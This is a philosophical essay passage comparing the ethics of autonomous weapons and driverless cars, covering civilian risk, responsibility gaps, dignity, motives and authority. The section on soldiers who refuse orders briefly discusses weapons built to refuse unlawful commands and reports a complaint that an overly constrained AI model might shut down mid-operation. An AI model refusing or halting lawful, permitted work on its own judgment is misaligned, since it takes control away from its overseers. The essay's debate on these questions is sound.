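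The most direct support for this premise comes from counting lives. If soldiers made a wrongful attack in 1 engagement in 50 and the weapon in 1 in 100, an army that refused the weapon would make 100 more wrongful attacks in every 10,000 engagements. Arkin's case for robots that obey the law of war depends on this kind of comparison. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, stresses the difficulty of building a machine that can follow the law, but finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason for adopting these weapons than reducing avoidable harm.

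Soldiers' lives count too. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's Principle of Unnecessary Risk, which holds, roughly, that commanders should not expose soldiers to deadly danger that a just mission doesn't require. Strawser used it to defend remotely piloted drones. Like Arkin's point about self-protection, it gives an army little reason to replace a remote pilot with AI, unless jamming cuts the radio link.

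### How much risk an army may impose on civilians

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons by analogy with ordinary engineering, rather than simply adding up lives. Nobody can build a bridge that will never collapse, so engineers work to a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a product must be given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If a once-in-300-years flood brings the bridge down, its builders may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, they argue, an army could be justified in using a weapon that sometimes attacks civilians.

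However, civilians don't choose to have a weapon overhead the way people choose to cross a bridge. Simpson and Müller therefore ask how the risk may be distributed. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die if nobody intervenes.

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
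| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduction at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Reducing the risk at a minority's expense saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that the rest are safer. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would reduce risk in this way. The attacking country's soldiers would be out of danger, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from human soldiers. Similarly, a dam that protects a valley might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it drowns fewer people than the floods did.

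Simpson and Müller would allow an autonomous weapon only if it poses less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and only if that risk is as low as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, mostly those used under water, in the air or in nearly empty country, and perhaps also those that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery. They want governments to license such weapons after thorough testing instead of banning them.

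A lower average rate of wrongful engagements doesn't guarantee that a weapon meets the first condition. Imagine a town of 10,000 civilians, 500 of whom carry farm tools. Soldiers wrongly attack 1 civilian in 1,000, or 10 people. The weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 100 of the people carrying tools, or 5 people, and nobody else. That halves the number of victims, but makes people carrying tools ten times as likely to be attacked. By this standard, Waymo's record is better than its average alone suggests, because injury crashes fell in every category the company listed, including those with pedestrians and cyclists.

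The number of attacks also matters. If a government fights three times as many engagements because it no longer risks its soldiers' lives, it will carry out 50 percent more wrongful attacks even if the error rate halves. Simpson and Müller call it a serious objection that autonomous weapons might make war too likely. Dombrovszki replies that gunpowder and steam power also gave some armies a large advantage, so anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason should reject every new military technology. But the danger is still real if other weapons share it, so an army has to estimate the total risk to civilians, including how often it will fight.

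### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who doubted that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, made the best-known objection to these weapons long before anyone used one there. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's decision:

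1. A war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for a killing that an AI chose for itself.
3. Armies should therefore not use weapons that make such choices.

Sparrow reached premise 2 by elimination. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they can't predict what it will do after learning from experience. The commander didn't control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. But a machine that could suffer in the way people do would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in a soldier's place wouldn't spare anyone. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who can make choices but is too young to take full responsibility for them.

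Simpson and Müller use this comparison to argue against him. Leaders who arm child soldiers are clearly responsible for the killings that follow, just as someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible for a resulting crash. A commander who sends out a weapon that may kill the wrong people is responsible for that decision, even without controlling each attack. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) divides the responsibility among the weapon's creators and the military and civilian leaders in charge of it.

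This leaves a smaller gap, because Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame when a weapon as reliable as morality requires still kills a civilian. They compare it to the malaria drug mefloquine. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations were up to 1 patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations would not show that the company had done wrong, but the company would still be responsible for selling the drug and might owe compensation. An army could similarly accept liability in advance for every wrongful attack. If the weapon also recorded the reasons for each attack, this would largely meet Sparrow's demand that grieving relatives be able to learn who was responsible and why.

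Not everyone thinks such replies are enough. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz writes that nobody has closed the gap in a way that takes wider ideas of moral responsibility seriously. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects as human beings. Paying compensation might satisfy a court without meeting that obligation.

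Sparrow's objection also applies to driverless cars, because they too act in ways their makers did not choose. Dombrovszki complains that philosophers treat this responsibility gap as a problem to solve for cars but as a reason to ban weapons. He is right in principle, but in practice somebody hit by a Waymo taxi knows which company to claim against, while somebody bombed from the air may never learn who launched the weapon. A lower failure rate would not narrow that difference, though better institutions could.

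### Whether it is worse to be killed by a machine

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro both objected to machines making decisions to kill even if the machines make few mistakes. Their arguments differ in detail, but the central idea is about dignity:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must recognise that person as a human being whose life has value.
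2. A machine can't do this.
3. Letting a machine make the decision therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim is a lawful target.

A common reply is that existing weapons don't recognise anyone either. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a mine can't identify who stepped on it. Critics who accept artillery therefore have to explain what further wrong an autonomous weapon involves. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it matters morally whether a person or a machine kills a soldier. *Is There a Right to Use Military Force*, a 2024 article, calls the dignity argument perhaps "more rhetorical than substantial", because it depends on a definition of dignity that its proponents may not be able to supply.

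Sparrow gave a careful version of the argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). He wrote that its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, much as a gesture can be rude in one country and harmless in another. Sparrow thought this was still enough to justify a ban. A reply with a similar title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies any such moral difference between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept.

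If convention matters, it could change. Simpson and Müller expect the horror of robot weapons to fade as robots become familiar, as shoppers' early dislike of self-checkout machines did. The comparison is weak, because shoppers benefit from the machines and can choose another till. People who live under armed drones might grow more afraid with experience. Still, a civilian in a war zone might well prefer a smaller chance of being killed by a machine to a larger chance of being killed by a soldier, and anyone who opposes robot weapons to protect civilians' dignity should take that preference seriously.

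The dignity argument barely applies to driverless cars. A car that fails to detect a cyclist hasn't decided to kill anyone. The argument could apply if the software had to choose which of two people to hit, but that is a rare emergency and not what the car is for. The dignity argument therefore separates cars from weapons better than the responsibility gap does, but it also implies that some weapons most people accept are wrong.

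### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser, the same philosopher who defended piloted drones, tried to find an objection that would survive any improvement in performance. As *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains, they grant that the weapons might one day make moral decisions as well as people do. Their argument is:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
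2. A machine can't act for moral reasons, even if it does what a good soldier would do.
3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine make these decisions.

Purves and colleagues' main example is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion. He obeys every rule on distinction and proportionality, but only because he likes following orders, and he doesn't care about the suffering of the people he kills. They argue that if sending him to war is troubling, sending a machine that doesn't care either should be just as troubling.

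Dombrovszki accepts the comparison but denies that it is a problem. Armies want machines that follow orders precisely and have no moral sense, so the resemblance is "not a bug, but a feature". He thinks it is enough for the commanders giving the orders to have the right intentions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the argument, and describes the argument's conclusion as *pro tanto*, meaning that it gives a reason against the weapons that other reasons could outweigh.

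Suppose that the sociopath would kill half as many civilians as any other available soldier. Many people would still dislike sending him, but it would be hard to explain to the families of the extra victims why the army had sent someone with better motives. The argument may well show that something is wrong with killing by machine, but not that this wrong is worse than the deaths a more accurate weapon would prevent.

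Purves and colleagues knew that their argument might rule out driverless cars, which could also face choices about who lives. They answered that cars exist to make travel safer and seldom face such choices, while weapons routinely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki objects that soldiers are lawful targets, so only the accidental killing of civilians should count, which makes the difference in frequency small. But this objection misses the point of the argument, which is that every killing, even a lawful one, must be done for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues were also prepared to accept that perhaps no AI could meet the high standard they would set for life-and-death decisions.

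### Soldiers who can refuse an order

All the figures so far have counted a weapon's mistakes. A government could also order a massacre, and a perfectly reliable weapon would carry it out:

1. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order to kill, and leaders know this.
2. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever the people who control it tell it to attack.
3. Replacing soldiers with such weapons therefore removes a check on leaders, however few mistakes the weapons make.

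Simpson and Müller say their two conditions don't answer the objection that autonomous weapons concentrate power and make it harder for soldiers to prevent unjust wars by refusing to fight. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, discusses the related objection that these weapons replace human agency with artificial agency. Amodei's point about the judgement of professional troops is also relevant to these objections.

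Replacing soldiers with drones might make it less likely that anyone refuses an order to kill. Suppose that a commander orders 100 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If one operator with the same 5% chance of refusing controls 100 drones, the chance of a refusal is only 5%. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. One refusal may not stop the killing, but it could leave a witness willing to testify.

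The best reply is that refusals are rare and that soldiers also commit atrocities nobody ordered. Engineers could make a weapon refuse certain orders, such as an order to attack a hospital, and it would do so every time without fear of punishment. It could be a better safeguard than a frightened recruit. However, the government that gives unlawful orders may also control the software, and the block would help only if the government couldn't remove it. Armed forces have reasons not to buy a weapon they can't override, since a refusal can look like a fault to them. Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic was partly that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

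Driverless taxis raise the same worry in a milder form. A government could order a fleet to lock its doors and take protesters to a police station, and there would be no drivers to refuse. That is a reason to limit who can control the taxis, but few people would give them up because of it, since the taxis aren't meant for carrying out orders to harm people.

### Three differences between cars and weapons

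Philosophers disagree about whether to treat driverless cars and autonomous weapons alike. Don Howard calls driverless cars a moral imperative in *Robots on the Road* and has also defended autonomous weapons, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. *When human beings are like drunk robots*, by Sparrow and a different Howard (2017), argues that human driving should be illegal once driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers for other people on the road. Yet Sparrow would not let reliability settle whether machines may kill. Whether this is a double standard depends on how the two cases differ.

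The difference between a car, which harms by accident, and a weapon, which harms by design, looks smaller if we consider only wrongful engagements. If a weapon attacks a farmer it has misidentified as a fighter, that is also a kind of accident. Dombrovszki adds that a weapon's purpose in a just war is to protect innocent people and restore peace, which is hardly worse than a taxi's purpose.

A more reliable car injures fewer people whoever owns it, but the value of a more reliable weapon depends on whether its owner is right to want the targets dead, because it kills more of them. In an unjust war, the aggressor's choice of weapon matters a good deal to the people defending themselves, although Dombrovszki says it doesn't matter whether the aggressor uses guns, drones or autonomous weapons, because its actions are wrong in any case. A case for lethal authority therefore has to include information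 about the owner's aims, which a driving record doesn't need.

One objection is that road users share the benefit of the risk, while targets don't. Simpson and Müller illustrate it with *The Wind in the Willows*. If only Toads have cars, then Rats, Badgers and Moles risk being run over and get nothing in return. They answer that civilians do benefit if the weapon replaces a more dangerous army. Pedestrians who never take a taxi benefit from Waymo's cars in the same way, if the cars replace human drivers.

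Both answers depend on the machine replacing something worse. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers they replaced, so they would have to drive more than five times as far to have as many. A weapon with half the soldiers' error rate would make as many errors as they did after only twice as many engagements. If an army uses the weapon in a place it would otherwise have left alone, civilians there get only the extra risk. So the difference between cars and weapons isn't absolute, but the benefit is much easier to lose with weapons. Lawful targets don't benefit at all, although they have no grounds for complaint if, as Simpson and Müller assume, they have lost their right not to be attacked.

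**Unlike a car's failure, a weapon's may start or widen a war.** Waymo's faults have affected several cars at once, but the damage has been limited to the road. A weapon that shoots down another country's aircraft by mistake could start a war, though this hasn't been the usual result. The United States and Britain remained allies after a Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado, for instance, but allies have good reason to accept each other's explanations, and rivals may not.

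Even a small chance that a wrongful attack starts a war could outweigh the attack's direct harm. If a wrongful attack kills two people on average, and 1 in 10,000 such attacks starts a war that kills 100,000, then the risk of war adds ten expected deaths to each attack. Nobody could measure such a small chance in trials, because showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 wrongful attacks without a war, by the rule of three.

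Soldiers' mistakes can start wars too, so a weapon that made fewer mistakes would also create fewer of these crises, unless its mistakes were more dangerous. They might be, because identical drones could make the same mistake along a whole border within minutes, which would look much more like an invasion than one nervous soldier's shot. This doesn't rule out autonomous weapons in principle, but halving the number of wrongful engagements could still leave the world less safe.

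### Why a better judge may have no right to decide

Evidence that someone decides well does not by itself give them the right to decide. Suppose a patient has to choose whether to have a risky operation, and the stranger in the next bed is a leading expert on the disease who would make the better choice far more often. The stranger may offer advice, but has no right to sign the consent form. If the stranger forged the patient's signature and the operation went well, the patient would still have good reason to be angry.

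A doctor could operate without asking if the patient were unconscious and about to die. But the doctor would be acting for the patient's benefit, while an autonomous weapon acts against the person it selects.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave a more general argument for basing authority on competence. Roughly, he argued that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directions than by relying on your own judgement. A commander who wants to avoid killing civilians could use this to justify following the recommendations of accurate software. That would be a good reason to hold fire when the software recommends it. But the commander couldn't offer this justification to the person under attack, who isn't following anyone's directions.

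Enemy soldiers never consent to human attackers either, as an advocate of the weapons could point out, so a soldier's authority to kill must come from something other than their consent. States claim that authority, the law of war limits it, and soldiers have it because of the position they hold. Schieman similarly says that whether you should obey a command depends largely on whether the person giving it stands in the right relation to you, as in his mother's saying, "my house, my rules".

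A state could pass a law giving that position to a machine. But a soldier's position comes with duties, such as refusing unlawful orders, explaining what happened and standing trial if necessary, and present software can't take these on. In practice, giving lethal authority to AI would mean permitting a commander to kill people whom no person has identified. A low failure rate is an important reason for a state to consider this, but the state would also have to decide where the permission applies, who can withdraw it, who answers for the deaths, and what happens when the commander's own orders are unlawful.

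Even driverless cars needed regulators' permission as well as a good safety record to use public roads. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, although they were still far safer than human drivers on ordinary streets. Californians who disagree with that decision can complain to the regulator or vote for someone who will change it, but civilians living under another country's drones can't do either.
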